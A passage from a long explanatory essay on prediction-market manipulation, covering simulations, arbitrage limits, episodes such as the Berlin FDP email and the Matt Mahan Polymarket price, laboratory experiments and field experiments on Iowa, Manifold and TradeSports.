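The whale needed about 40% of all the money, or roughly 67 times the average trader's budget, to cause what Smart and colleagues call meaningful error. They take this as a sign of considerable resilience, but the threshold reflects the whale's small bias as much as the market's strength. By their own formula, a whale with 40% of the money and a ten-cent bias moves the price by only four cents. A subsidised trader who staked everything on Yes in the same market would need 8% of the money to raise the price by four cents, and with 40% could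 raise it by twenty.

How much a four-cent shift matters probably also depends on how noisy the simulated price already was. The typical gap between price and truth ranged from about 7 to 30 cents across the researchers' validation runs, and a four-cent shift is hard to see among errors that large. A newspaper reader might notice it more easily. Smart and colleagues point out that people often read a price as a statement of who is ahead, and near 0.50 a small error can change who that appears to be.

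Some of the model's assumptions make the market seem harder to manipulate than a real one. The simulated traders ignore the effect of their own orders on the price. In a real market, a large trader correcting the price holds back because each purchase makes the next one more expensive, so the correction is weaker than in the simulation. The subsidised trader has no such reason to hold back, because moving the price is the goal. The simulated traders also receive a new, independent signal of the truth every round. Real election traders mostly read the same polls, so their errors cancel out less.

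Other assumptions make the simulated market easier to manipulate. Nobody suspects that a whale is present, so the discounting that Hanson relies on never happens. Nobody deposits new money after noticing a mistake, although the simulated distortions raised the profits of well-informed traders. The whale has no sponsor to refill its starting budget, which is one reason to expect its effect to be temporary. The formula keeps the whale's share of the money constant, so it describes a subsidised trader better than the simulation does.

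The results on herding, the model's version of learning from the price, are weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. With a whale holding 30% of the money, the researchers varied how much weight other traders gave the price, from zero to one. Small and moderate weights made little difference to how fast the market recovered. The price swung back and forth and recovered more slowly only when traders followed it and nothing else. Deference to the price still makes a continuing push much cheaper for the sponsor, even if the price recovers once the push stops.

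### Why the correcting money may not come

These calculations treat W, the wealth of the other traders, as fixed. Hanson would object that a distortion makes W grow, because profit attracts money. If the price is held at 0.50, a stake on No earns an expected 40%. At 0.35 it earns less than 8%. Few people will go to much trouble for that return, so a sponsor who wants only a small distortion has less reason to worry about W growing.

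Even large potential profits can fail to attract capital. *The Limits of Arbitrage* (Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) studies professional traders who bet against mispricing with other people's money. Their investors cannot judge the strategy and see only its results. If the mispricing grows, the traders lose money on paper, and some investors withdraw their funds just when the bet has become more attractive.

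"The Limits of Arbitrage" gives a numerical example in which an asset will certainly be worth 1 dollar in the end. Pessimistic traders would push its price down to 0.70, but professionals with 0.20 dollars to invest per unit of the asset support it at 0.90. If the pessimism deepens by another 0.10, the professionals lose 15% on their holdings, investors pull out some of what remains, and their funds fall to about 0.16. The price drops to 0.76, whereas it would have been 0.80 if the professionals had kept their 0.20. A sponsor could exploit this by pushing the price hard enough, early enough, to make the traders correcting it look incompetent to their backers.

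Event contracts remove some of the danger. A trader who thinks Yes is too expensive can buy No and pay for it in full, so no lender can demand more money if the price moves against the trader. Gromb and Vayanos (2010), in *Limits of Arbitrage*, list the main obstacles to correcting a price as risk, the expense of selling short, limits on borrowing and a shortage of the trader's own capital. Short selling is hardly an obstacle when No shares are for sale. But paying in full makes the shortage of capital worse, because every dollar staked is unavailable until the contract settles or the trader sells.

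Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, measured the return traders require for this wait. For months, a No share in Polymarket's contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025 cost about 96 cents. The buyers presumably thought the chance of his return was below 4%. A trader who paid 96 cents earned about 4.2% for locking the money up for most of a year. Gebele and Matthes used many near-certain contracts to estimate an average required return of 3% to 7% a year, depending on the method.

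A trader who requires a 5% annual return will pay at most about 67 cents for a No share that is worth 70 cents and settles in a year. Yes can therefore trade at 33 cents instead of 30 without giving that trader a reason to act, even before allowing for risk. The gap is only about a third of a cent for a contract that settles next month, but much wider for one that settles several years from now, as many contracts on the future of AI do. Interest on deposits narrows the gap. Kalshi pays it, and Polymarket has offered it on selected long-running contracts.

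Polymarket traders show the same reluctance to lock up money even when the outcome carries no risk. In a contest with several candidates, exactly one Yes share will pay, so a complete set is worth 1 dollar. If the set costs 97 cents, a trader can buy it and wait for settlement. When No shares are too cheap instead, Polymarket lets traders convert a bundle of them into cash and other shares immediately. Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, found 2,098 episodes of the first kind, which requires waiting, and only 36 of the second. More than half of the episodes whose length they examined lasted over 50 minutes. Their comparison cannot prove that the conversion rule caused the difference, but a trader who will not lock up money for a certain profit is unlikely to do so for a risky one.

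Simpler errors disappear quickly. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examined 3,042 basketball markets and found only seven cases in which a trader could have made a sure profit within a single market during a game. They lasted a median of 3.6 seconds. Opportunities that combined bets in several markets were usually too small to matter. The order book held so few offers that about three quarters of these opportunities were limited to an average of 15 shares. This limit should matter less to a trader correcting a price that a sponsor is holding up, because the sponsor's standing offer to buy thousands of overpriced shares provides the missing depth.

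A harder argument to answer is that the money needed to correct a price may arrive late. *Slow Moving Capital* describes an episode in which price gaps stayed wide for several months after the market had recovered and the threat of new legislation had passed, apparently because the traders who normally close such gaps had lost their funding. Money can also arrive late when traders haven't lost funding. On Kalshi's 2024 election markets, according to Crane and Strumpf, purchases rose from $0.3 million on the opening day to $114 million on election day, and the last five days accounted for 63% of the month's total. Holding a price in early October would therefore have meant outbidding only a small fraction of the money present in November.

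A few heavy traders also do most of the trading, as they did on Kalshi in 2024. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that 1% of wallets, the accounts from which people trade, controlled 68% of the volume in markets on the 2026 midterm elections. These wallets do not necessarily act together, and they may hold a different share of the capital, since volume counts the same dollar each time it trades. But with trading this concentrated, the size of W in a given contract can depend on whether a few dozen people are paying attention to that contract.

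In a presidential race, traders surely have enough money to correct a wrong price. Kalshi's presidential prices beat every poll-based forecast that Crane and Strumpf tested. But Kalshi also opened contracts on 24 House districts six days before the election, and these drew less than 250,000 dollars in total. FiveThirtyEight's forecasting model was more accurate than the prices of those contracts. Traders who relied on the model would have made money betting against the prices, but too few did so to close the gap. If the traders in one such district had 10,000 dollars between them and believed a candidate had a 30% chance of winning, a sponsor could have held the price at 0.50 with 4,000 dollars. The sponsor would have lost 1,600 dollars on average if the traders were right about the chance.

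## The case that the harm lies in how prices are read

Hanson expects other traders to correct a wrong price, and his critics answer that a rich enough sponsor can outlast those traders. Some critics worry less about how accurate the price will be over time than about what people do with it. They argue that a short distortion does damage if someone reports it or acts on it. A newspaper that prints a wrong price in the morning has misled its readers even if traders correct the price that afternoon. These critics also argue that an accurate price loses much of its value once readers suspect that someone has tampered with it.

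Eric Zitzewitz raised an early version of this objection in 2007 on Midas Oracle, a group blog about prediction markets. His post, "Is Manipulation Good for a Prediction Market? Accuracy Isn't Everything", was a reply to Giberson. Giberson responded with another post, on what should be done about manipulation.

The subtitle points to a gap in Hanson's case. Even if he is right about average accuracy, a manipulated price can badly mislead the people who read it. In the earlier example, an unpredictable manipulator made research worthwhile and cut the typical price error from 8.7 cents to 7.1. Suppose this happens in 99 markets, but in the hundredth a manipulator pushes the price 50 cents off on the day a newspaper quotes it. The typical error across all hundred markets is still slightly below 8.7 cents, even though the newspaper's readers saw a price that was 50 cents wrong.

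### The Berlin email of 1999

During the 1999 campaign for Berlin's state parliament, the Free Democratic Party (FDP) openly asked its members to push up its price on a political stock market. The newspaper *Tagesspiegel* was printing the market's prices daily, and they put the FDP at 4.23%. According to *When Predictions Become News*, a December 2025 essay from Free Systems, party headquarters emailed members that many citizens took these prices for opinion poll results, so it was important that the FDP's price rise in the last days of the campaign, and members should buy. A party needs 5% of the vote to enter Berlin's parliament, so a figure just below that was presumably especially worrying for the FDP.

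The email is good evidence of motive, since the party hoped to influence newspaper readers and gave no sign of caring about trading profits. Neither Free Systems nor Choo and colleagues, who also cite the episode, report how far the price moved or whether the party gained any votes, so their accounts don't show whether the plan worked.

Giberson mentions a similar appeal by James Miceli, a candidate for the US Congress in Massachusetts. Miceli's website asked visitors to show their support by buying his shares on Inkling, a play-money market. The appeal had not worked by the morning Giberson checked. A public appeal also lets every other trader anticipate the manipulation, and in Hanson's model manipulators have the least power when other traders expect them.

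### The 96% price for Matt Mahan

A trader acting alone gives no such warning. Matt Mahan, the mayor of San José, entered the race for governor of California on 29 January 2026 (Bloomberg Government, *Silicon Valley Darling Jumps Into California Governor's Race*, 2026). The Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, said that a Polymarket user called Fine-Tributary then spent more than $44,000 on contracts that would pay if Mahan won. The price rose to 96%, while polls gave him about 4%.

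Other traders then bought the opposite side, and the price gradually fell. Meanwhile, the *New York Post* and the *California Post* reported a huge surge of support for Mahan. Many influencers repeated the figure on social media without asking whether a single trader was behind it.

The spending and polling figures hold up. Orrery's *Fine-Tributary*, a page that tracks the account, lists three purchases of Mahan contracts at about the same time, for $14,000, $20,000 and $10,000. San José Spotlight (2026), a local news site, reports that three polls put Mahan below 5%. But it gives his highest Polymarket price as 36%, on the day he entered the race.

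Both figures could be right, because Polymarket displays the last trade price when the best offers to buy and sell are far apart. A large purchase that uses up the offers to sell can leave such a gap. The site could have shown 96% until someone placed a new order, while a chart that recorded prices less often never rose above 36%. If so, the price was at 96% only briefly. None of these accounts gives the duration, so the episode is not evidence of how long $44,000 will keep a price high.

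Fine-Tributary may not have caused the whole rise. Mahan's price on Kalshi reached 33% the next day. Kalshi's traders may have been copying Polymarket, or traders on both exchanges may have been excited about a new candidate with wealthy supporters in Silicon Valley.

The motive for the purchases is also unclear. Roughly three months later, the account had sold nothing and was down about 41,000 dollars. That counts against a bluff, because a bluffer has to sell at the higher price to make money. It is equally consistent with a subsidised trader and with an enthusiastic supporter who bought carelessly.

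Comparing a price with a poll can also make an error look larger than it is, because a poll measures support today, whereas the price is supposed to measure the chance of winning. On 13 March, Mahan was trading at 13% on Kalshi and 8% on Polymarket. Jack Such, a Kalshi spokesperson, told San José Spotlight that 13% was not necessarily too high for a candidate polling at 5%, since traders probably expected his support to grow. Four days later, Francia (2026), in *Mahan Hits 26% on Prediction Markets While Polling at 3% Statewide*, reported that his price had nearly doubled in 72 hours. Such's argument could explain 13%, and perhaps even 26%, but hardly 96% for a candidate near the back of a crowded field four months before the primary.

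### Thin markets on national television

Moving a price that journalists quote can cost far less than 44,000 dollars. Kalshi is CNN's official prediction market partner, and commentators on CNN's segment "The Odds" often use Kalshi's prices to discuss candidates' chances, according to Fortune (2026). When discussing who would be the next Speaker of the House, CNN's Harry Enten cited a Kalshi market with only 16,000 dollars in total trading. The order books of markets of similar size suggest that a few hundred dollars could shift the odds by ten percentage points, bangkokbiznews reports.

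That estimate comes from comparable markets, since the total traded in a market does not show how many offers are standing at a given moment. Moving the price in a busy market still costs far more. In December 2025, raising the price of JD Vance winning the next presidential election from 30 to 33 cents on Kalshi would have taken a little more than 30,000 dollars, by Free Systems' reading of the order book. That is hundreds of times as much per point as in the small markets. A viewer who sees only a percentage cannot tell which kind of market it came from.

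Most markets on this year's congressional races were also easy to move in August. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *A Handful of Bettors Are Setting the Odds on the 2026 Midterms*, a summary of its analysis of Polymarket, classes 87% of these markets as open to manipulation, because either traders had staked less than $10,000 or very few of them had staked most of the money. Four in five markets had fewer than 100 wallets trading. Only ten had reached 1,000, about the number of people in a typical political poll.

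In defence of its prices' reliability, Kalshi told Fortune (2026) that events priced at 60% happen nearly 60% of the time, and that traders who profit from the correct outcome keep manipulators in check. The first claim could be true despite a good deal of manipulation. Suppose Kalshi checks 1,000 events priced at 60%, and manipulators have pushed ten of those prices up from an accurate 50%. About 599 of the events would happen instead of 600. This kind of test could not detect the difference, but the ten manipulated prices may be the ones shown on television.

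Kalshi's second claim depends on how quickly traders respond. Timing also matters for any action by the exchanges. Michigan Public's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) quotes a critic who complains that the platforms promise surveillance but catch people "after the fact". By then, a broadcast has already gone out.

### Whether readers act on what they see

A misleading report does political damage only if it changes what somebody does. The two main theories of how voters react imply opposite reasons to manipulate the price. Voters may join a candidate who seems to be winning, which gives supporters a reason to push the price up. Or they may stay at home when their candidate looks safe, so a nervous front-runner could gain by pushing her own price down.

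Evidence for either effect is thin. Free Systems describes a study by Enos and Fowler of a race for the Massachusetts legislature that had ended in a tie. Before the rerun, the researchers told some randomly chosen voters that a single vote had decided the previous result. Turnout barely changed. In large field experiments, Gerber and colleagues showed voters different poll results, which changed their beliefs about how close the race was but had little effect on whether they voted. In Swiss referendums, widely publicised close polls seem to have raised turnout by a few percentage points at most.

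These studies mostly concern turnout, and a price could matter more to people choosing between similar candidates. In March, California's Democratic Party chair was urging candidates with little support to leave the governor's race, for fear that Republicans would take both places in the final round. A price of 36% gives a candidate in that position an argument for staying in and donors a reason to keep donating. Nobody has shown that Mahan's price had this effect, but campaigns do use prices to promote their candidates. Eric Swalwell, another Democrat in the race, told an audience that "we sit on top of every poll, every predictive market", and posted a Kalshi chart that showed him ahead. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Odds Are Shaping Political Narratives, Raising Manipulation Questions* stresses that nothing about Swalwell's case suggests manipulation.

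A market price can also cause trouble after an election. Before the first round of the Los Angeles mayoral election in June 2026, traders on Kalshi and Polymarket favoured Spencer Pratt, a former reality television star, to finish second, although the largest polls of likely voters had him third. He came third and missed the run-off. Some of his supporters then cited the market prices as evidence of fraud, and Michigan Public's *Kalshi and Polymarket crack down on paid influencers claiming election fraud* (2026) suggests that the prices may have helped make the race a target for conspiracy theories. This did not require any manipulation, only that supporters treat a forecast as stronger evidence than the vote count.

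People can also try to discredit a price they dislike by alleging manipulation, which is easy to do whether or not any has happened. In 1916, newspapers regularly reported the odds from New York's election betting, which had Charles Evans Hughes ahead of Woodrow Wilson. Democrats did not want to seem to be losing, so they claimed that someone had rigged the market, and the press reported that as well.

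### Observers who were not misled, and managers who lost trust

Laboratory experiments can separate the effect of manipulation from the effect of suspecting it, because the experimenter knows the truth. Oprea, Porter and colleagues (2008), in *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?*, had traders with private information exchange simple assets. Other participants, who had no information of their own, watched the prices and forecast what the assets were worth. The prices reflected only part of what the traders knew, but they improved the forecasts significantly.

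In a second version, the experimenters gave some traders a stake in what the observers forecast. Those traders tried to distort prices, but the researchers found no evidence that the observers' forecasts became less accurate. This is a more direct test of whether traders can mislead an audience than the 2006 experiment, in which nobody outside the market had to interpret the prices.

Choo and colleagues asked instead whether people would act on prices. They ran 14 sessions with students at the University of Exeter. Each session had eight traders, four "managers" and 14 rounds of trading, for 196 markets in all. In each round, one of three possible states was true. The researchers ruled out one false state for four traders and the other false state for the remaining four, so the traders could identify the true state only by combining their information.

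The traders had two minutes to buy and sell three contracts, one for each state. The managers saw the price of every trade and then voted on a policy. Choosing the policy that matched the true state earned each manager 400 units of experimental money, and choosing either of the others lost 400. Keeping the status quo earned a guaranteed 100. A manager who cared only about the average result should have voted for a policy when at least 62.5% sure it was right.

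In some rounds, two of the eight traders were manipulators, who would earn 1,000 units if the managers chose a policy the manipulators knew to be wrong. In half the sessions, the experimenters announced whether manipulators were present. In the other half, they told the managers and ordinary traders only that there was a 50% chance that manipulators were present.

| Manipulators | What managers knew | Highest price marked the true state | Votes that followed the highest price | Average payoff from actual votes | Payoff from always following the highest price |
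|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absent | Absent | 93% | 89% | 312 | 343 |
| Absent | 50% chance | 95% | 76% | 237 | 374 |
| Present | Present | 75% | 59% | 78 | about 200 |
| Present | 50% chance | 68% | 58% | 78 | 143 |

Suspicion alone did not make the prices worse at identifying the true state, but managers who merely suspected manipulation followed the prices less often and gave up 137 of the 374 units they could have earned.

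Those managers had good reason to be wary, since they could not know that a particular market was clean. A fairer comparison averages over all the rounds in which they had been told there was a 50% chance of a manipulator. In those rounds, always following the highest price would have earned 242 units a round, while their votes earned about 146. They were therefore too suspicious, even allowing for the manipulators who were present.

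When manipulators were present, managers earned less from their votes than the 100 units they could have had by ignoring the market and keeping the status quo. Many voted for a policy other than the one with the highest price. Caution cannot explain this, because the status quo was the cautious choice. Yet a clear price signal was usually right. In sessions where the experimenters announced the manipulators, the highest price was at least four times the next in 15 markets, and it indicated the true state in 14 of them. The manipulators earned 605 to 667 units on average, compared with the 250 they would have earned if they had done nothing and the managers had chosen correctly.

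The evidence on pure suspicion is only suggestive. It comes from comparing seven sessions with seven others. The share of rounds in which managers chose the right policy fell from 93% to 76%, which narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance, while the rise in votes for the status quo just meets it.

The two experiments are compatible because a price can be informative even when fear of manipulation keeps people from using it. Oprea and colleagues tested whether manipulation made forecasts worse, while Choo and colleagues tested, among other things, whether people used good prices when they feared manipulation.

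The tasks differed as well. A forecaster who half trusts a price can move their forecast halfway towards it, so a small loss of trust has a small effect. A manager has to choose one option, so a fall in confidence from 65% to 60% is enough to switch their vote from the right policy to the status quo. The markets in the earlier experiment also already combined information only partly, so manipulators had less accuracy to destroy.

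Some readers of the prices do seem to have been fooled. When manipulators were present, 21% to 26% of the managers' votes went to the false policy that the manipulators were promoting. The well-funded manipulators in Deck, Lin and Porter's experiment did more damage. According to Choo and colleagues, inexperienced observers' forecasts in that experiment were negatively correlated with the truth. Oprea and colleagues therefore showed that observers can resist manipulation under some conditions, but the later experiments found others in which they do not.

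### Decision markets and refunds

The managers in these experiments could disregard a price they distrusted. An organisation using a decision market, in the form Hanson has proposed for governments and firms, gives up that choice. It opens a market on how well each option would turn out and commits to the option that traders rate most highly. Nobody will learn how the rejected options would have done, so the exchange cancels all bets on them and refunds the money.

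Suppose a firm will launch either product A or product B. Each product has a market on whether it would meet its sales target, and the firm will launch the one with the higher price. The true chances are 50% for A and 60% for B, and the prices start at those values. An executive wants the firm to launch A. Both markets use Hanson's scoring rule with b set to 1,000 dollars, as in the earlier examples.

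The executive can spend about 203 dollars on No shares in B, which lowers B's price from 0.60 to 0.49, just below A's. If B's price is still below A's when the firm decides, the firm launches A and the exchange refunds the 203 dollars. The executive has then changed the decision at no cost except having the money tied up for a while. If other traders restore B's price in time, the firm launches B and the bet stands, with an expected loss of about 24 dollars.

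Pushing A up instead, from 0.50 to 0.61, takes about 248 dollars and reverses the risk. The executive gets a refund if the push fails and expects to lose about 25 dollars if it succeeds. Someone confident of success should therefore push the rival option's price down.

Refunds also weaken the correcting traders' incentive. In an ordinary market, anyone who buys B at 0.49 expects to make 11 cents a share whatever the other traders do. In the decision market, that trader makes money only if the firm launches B. A small purchase that lifts B to 0.495 leaves it below A, so the trader gets the stake back but no profit. A trader who restores B to 0.60 expects to make about 24 dollars, but one who can afford only part of the correction depends on others to supply the rest. If they all expect A to win, none of them has a reason to buy B.

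A firm could keep the final say and treat the prices as advice. The executive could then no longer count on winning the decision by pushing the price, or on getting a refund. But its managers would have to judge which prices to trust, and the managers in Exeter did that badly.

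## Do prices return after a single push?

The damage a false price can do depends partly on how long it lasts. If other traders reverse a push within an hour, as Hanson would hope, it misleads only the people who looked during that hour. If they take two months, a sponsor can pay once to move the price a few points and keep some of that change for much of a campaign. Researchers have tested this by making uninformed bets themselves and tracking the price afterwards. Experiments before 2025 mostly suggested that prices recover quickly, but a much larger one has since found effects that last for weeks.

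### Cancelled bets at the racetrack

An early test took place at racetracks, which use pari-mutuel betting. The track pools all the money bet on a race, takes a cut and divides the rest among those who backed the winner. A horse's odds depend on its share of the pool, so a large bet changes them at once. In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, Camerer (1998) matched pairs of horses with similar odds, bet $500 or $1,000 on one horse and used the other as a control. Camerer cancelled the bets before the race, after about 12 minutes according to Rasooly and Rozzi.

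The bets visibly moved the odds, but their net effect on other people's betting was close to zero. Camerer first concluded, in *Can Asset Markets be Manipulated?* (Camerer, 1996), that bettors had not mistaken the bets for information. The more cautious published version reports a slight tendency for money to follow the bets and suggests that some bettors read information into them while others did not, so their reactions roughly cancelled out.

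Cancelling a bet also removes the push. Suppose a $50,000 pool includes $5,000 on one horse. Another $500 raises the horse's share from 10% to about 10.9%, and cancelling that bet returns the share to 10% even if nobody else reacts. Camerer's result therefore shows that a brief push attracted few followers on balance, but it provides little evidence on whether other bettors would have corrected a bet that stayed in the pool.

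Racetrack bettors also have little reason to take an early bet seriously. Rhode and Strumpf (2006) point out in *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* that the payout on a horse shrinks as more people back it, so anyone with inside information should wait until the last moment. Most of the money arrives just before the race. In an election market, buyers lock in the price when they buy, so an informed trader doesn't have this reason to wait, and an early purchase is more believable.

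### Election markets from Wall Street to Iowa

The New York election betting that Democrats called rigged in 1916 ran from 1880 to 1944. It peaked in 1916, when people wagered the equivalent of $158 million in 2000 dollars, more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives took part, and their opponents often accused them of betting to make a candidate look strong.

Rhode and Strumpf collected 3,701 daily prices and found 46 such accusations. In 27 cases the accusers alleged fake bets, which were either bets between confederates or offers that the bettor withdrew once someone accepted. These cases had little effect on prices. The other 19 concerned real money. In presidential races, accusations of pro-Republican betting coincided with a fall of about two points in the Democrat's price, which recovered the next day. Accusations of pro-Democratic betting coincided with a rise of about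 12 points over two days, most of which disappeared within the week.

In all races combined, however, including those for governor and mayor, the Democrat's price was still between four and five points above its usual level for that race five days after an accusation of pro-Democratic betting. In the week before the accusation, it had stayed within two points of that level. Rhode and Strumpf conclude overall that prices returned quickly, but they acknowledge that manipulation may have lasted longer in local races. The accusations are also poor evidence of manipulation, because some of the price changes may have followed real news and nobody knows where prices would have gone without manipulation.

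Prices recovered much faster in two episodes on TradeSports in 2004. On 15 October, the price of George W. Bush's re-election fell from 54 to 10 in about three minutes, on roughly 21,000 dollars of trading. The exchange confirmed that a single investor's trades had caused the fall. Three minutes after the selling stopped, the price was statistically indistinguishable from its earlier level. After a 13-point fall on 13 September, the price took about 45 minutes to recover.

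The October seller would have lost at least 2,700 dollars by buying the contracts back straight away. But the seller may have wanted publicity. A price drop lasting a few minutes was enough to get the episode into the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost 200,000 dollars.

Rhode and Strumpf could be surer of the motive in their third case because one of them was the trader. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, limited each person's stake to 500 dollars. About a thousand traders were active in its two linked markets on the 2000 presidential election, one on who would win the most votes and the other on the candidates' vote shares. On 11 evenings from July to November, the researcher bet in one or both markets, for a total of 3,116 dollars, or about 2% of all trading. The researcher used a digit of the previous day's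 Dow Jones index to choose which candidate to favour, so the bets contained no information about the election.

The researcher traded late in the evening, when few people were watching and other traders would find it hard to tell whether there was fresh news. On average, the bets raised the price of the favoured contract by 4% within half an hour. Other traders reversed half of that increase within two hours and all of it within twelve.

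Some pushes lasted longer. In the later part of the campaign, the average initial rise was 8%. About half of that rise remained after five hours, and it took a day to disappear completely. The effect of betting in both markets at once also took about a day to wear off, perhaps because someone with real inside information would have traded in both. When the researcher traded in only one market, the price in the other barely moved, which suggests that most traders did not treat the bets as new information.

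Eleven evenings are too few to detect a small lasting effect. After two hours, half of the average effect remained, but it was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Testing whether a point or two remains after a month takes hundreds of markets.

### The Manifold experiments

Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets on Manifold to three groups. They bought Yes shares in the first group until each price rose by five points, bought No shares in the second until each price fell by five, and left the third alone. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days. Because the assignment was random, news and ordinary trading should affect all three groups alike on average, so any lasting gap between them is an effect of the pushes.

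Each market had at least ten traders and at least a month left to run. Traders used Manifold's own currency, mana, and the researchers chose only markets where a five-point push would cost 200 mana (2 dollars at the time) or less. The questions ranged from wars and elections to Taylor Swift, and about one in eight concerned AI.

The pushes opened a gap of 10 points between the markets pushed up and those pushed down. After a week the gap was still about 7.5 points, so traders had undone only a quarter of it. After 30 days it was 6.9 points. The researchers had expected much more of it to disappear by then, so they decided to check the prices again at 60 days. The gap was then 5.6 points, with a margin of error of roughly 2.6 points. That average includes 46 markets that had already settled, where an old push could no longer matter. In the remaining 771, the gap was 5.9 points.

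Upward pushes may have lasted better than downward ones. After a week, prices were about 4.4 points higher in the markets pushed up, and 3.1 points lower in those pushed down, than in the markets the researchers left alone. The difference in size between the two effects could easily be due to chance.

Recovery also varied by type of market. This table shows the gap after one week. Metaculus is a separate forecasting site whose estimates Manifold traders often discuss.

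| Feature of the market | Gap with the feature | Gap without it | Probability of a difference this large by chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some trading in the previous 24 hours | 4.9 points | 8.1 points | 4% |
| Same question on Metaculus | 5.3 points | 7.7 points | 10% |
| At least the median number of traders | 6.7 points | 8.3 points | 6% |
| At least the median number of comments | 6.9 points | 8.4 points | 7% |
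| At least the median total volume | 6.9 points | 8.1 points | 19% |

As the first row shows, most of the markets had no trades in the day before the push, and without trading a price stays where the last trade left it. In markets with some trading that day, about half of the push disappeared within a week. The differences in the other rows are in the same direction but less certain. Busy markets also differ from quiet ones in other ways, so the table does not prove that activity caused the faster recovery.

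Rasooly and Rozzi then repeated the test with real money. In September 2024 Manifold had announced markets in a second currency, which users could exchange for dollars at close to one for one. Between December 2024 and February 2025 they pushed prices in 110 of these markets, with half of the possible directions again decided by chance. They used four-point pushes because their first results were already circulating and a run of identical five-point bets might have looked suspicious. The average push cost $15.72 and the most expensive cost $175.

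The initial gap of 8 points shrank to 5.9 after one day and 4.6 after six days. Traders had undone about 42% of it by then, compared with 25% after a week in the first experiment. But the dollar markets were busier on average. Among markets with some trading in the previous day, traders undid 43% in the dollar markets and 51% in the mana markets, so real money did not clearly speed up the correction.

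### Why prices go only part of the way back

Rasooly and Rozzi explain the partial recovery with a model of log-utility traders trading with an automated market maker. Suppose a manipulator raises the price from 0.50 to 0.55. A trader who thinks the event has a probability of 0.80 finds Yes shares less attractive and sells some. One who thinks it is 0.52 switches from Yes to No, and one who thinks it is 0.30 buys more No shares. All of them push the price down, whatever their opinion of the event.

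The other traders stop before the price gets back to 0.50, because the manipulator still owns the shares. In a simple example, eleven traders have 100 dollars each and all believe that the probability is 0.50. With 1,000 shares of each kind in the program's reserves, the manipulator buys 201 Yes shares to raise the price to 0.55. To bring it back to 0.50, the other traders would have to hold 201 No shares between them. But at 0.50 a No share offers them risk and no expected profit, so they would not want to hold any.

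The price settles where the expected profit is just enough to justify the remaining risk. At about 0.524, each trader wants between nine and ten No shares, and together they want about 106. That leaves 95 of the manipulator's Yes shares not offset, just enough to keep the program's price at 0.524. The traders have undone only slightly more than half of the push, even though none of them has made a mistake or taken the manipulator for an informed buyer.

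More traders undo more of a push because they bring more money and can share the risk. In the researchers' simulations, where traders' beliefs ranged evenly from 0 to 1, eleven traders eventually undid 40% of a five-point push and 61 traders undid 82%. Eleven traders undid more, 52%, when they all put the probability at 0.50. Such agreement may be another reason for Camerer's result, since the same horses race repeatedly and bettors probably have similar ideas of what their odds should be.

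A push lasts longer when traders learn from the price, because they see less error in it and bet less against it. In the simulation with eleven traders and varied beliefs, giving the price a weight of 40% reduced the eventual recovery from 40% to 33%, and a weight of 80% reduced it to 16%. When traders relied on the price alone, the price did not recover at all.

The comparison with Metaculus was meant to test this part of the model, since a trader who can look up an outside forecast has less need to learn from the market. Traders undid 47% of the gap within a week on questions that also appeared on Metaculus, and 23% on the others. This fits the model, but only about 76 of the 817 markets were on Metaculus, and those questions may have attracted more attention. The field data cannot show how much of the lasting effect came from learning, from traders' reluctance to take risks, or from nobody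 trading. The distinction matters to a sponsor mainly because a price that lasted only because nobody was trading could reverse once trading resumes, whereas traders who have accepted the new price have no reason to change it.

### How far the result reaches

The first experiment's use of play money is a weaker objection than it looks, because users could turn the currency, mana, into charitable donations at 100 mana to the dollar. When Manifold announced that it would cut mana's donation value to a tenth, it gave users a short period to donate at the old rate, and the number of donations to the most popular charity fund rose more than a hundredfold. Manifold's prices were also well calibrated (events priced near 40% happened about 40% of the time), and the dollar markets gave similar results.

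The small size of the markets matters more. A trader who fully reversed a five-point push at 0.50 could expect to make only about 10 cents' worth of mana, even if the push had cost the full 2 dollars. Reversing an average push in the dollar markets would have earned about 60 cents. Automated programs do much of the trading on Manifold and look for such errors, but few people would spend an evening researching a question for so little. The original markets had an average of 27 traders each at the time of the push, compared with about a thousand active traders in Iowa's presidential markets. That difference alone could account for much of the gap between Iowa's recovery within hours and the original markets' incomplete recovery after two months.

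The size of the push also matters. Few traders would question a price that rose from 50% to 55% in a day, but Matt Mahan's price of 96% gave them a clear reason to bet against him. Traders also earn more by correcting larger errors, which may help explain why the 44-point fall on TradeSports lasted only minutes. Rasooly and Rozzi suspect that medium-sized pushes have the greatest lasting effect, because small ones move the price too little and very large ones are not credible. They tested only pushes of four and five points, so this remains a guess. They also made only one trade per market, and expect a manipulator who could buy repeatedly to do better.

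Their model predicts that the same group of traders would undo less of a five-point push on a large exchange, where such a push costs far more, because undoing it ties up more of their money. An expensive purchase may also look more like the work of an informed trader. But markets that are expensive to move usually attract more and richer traders, which speeds up the recovery in the model.

Nobody appears to have settled this question by repeating the experiment on Kalshi or Polymarket. The closest later work is the 2026 simulation in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, which involved no real traders. In it, distortions also last longer when traders are slow to learn from new evidence. The field experiments leave untested a wide range of trading volumes between Iowa's presidential markets, where pushes faded within a day, and Manifold's dollar markets, where more than half of the push remained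 after six days. The Kalshi market on the next Speaker of the House that CNN quoted falls in that range, with about a tenth of the volume of the Iowa markets and about ninety times the average volume of the Manifold markets.

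## Can a trader who keeps buying hold the price?

In the Iowa and Manifold experiments, the researchers placed their bets and then left other traders to respond. A sponsor who wants a price to stay high would buy again whenever it fell. Several traders did something like this on the Irish exchange Intrade and its predecessor, TradeSports. One of them kept a presidential candidate's price almost unchanged for hours while the same candidate's price was falling on another exchange.

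### Repeated pushes, 2004 to 2008

The seller who cut George W. Bush's price to 10 for a few minutes in October 2004 had apparently attacked it three times before. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets Have Arrived!* (2004) quotes the commentator Donald Luskin, whose sources at TradeSports attributed all four sell-offs to one person. The first, in mid-September, took the price from the mid-60s to 49.6. The next two, during or just after presidential debates, each lowered it by about six points. The last was a single order to sell 10,000 contracts, twice the normal daily volume.

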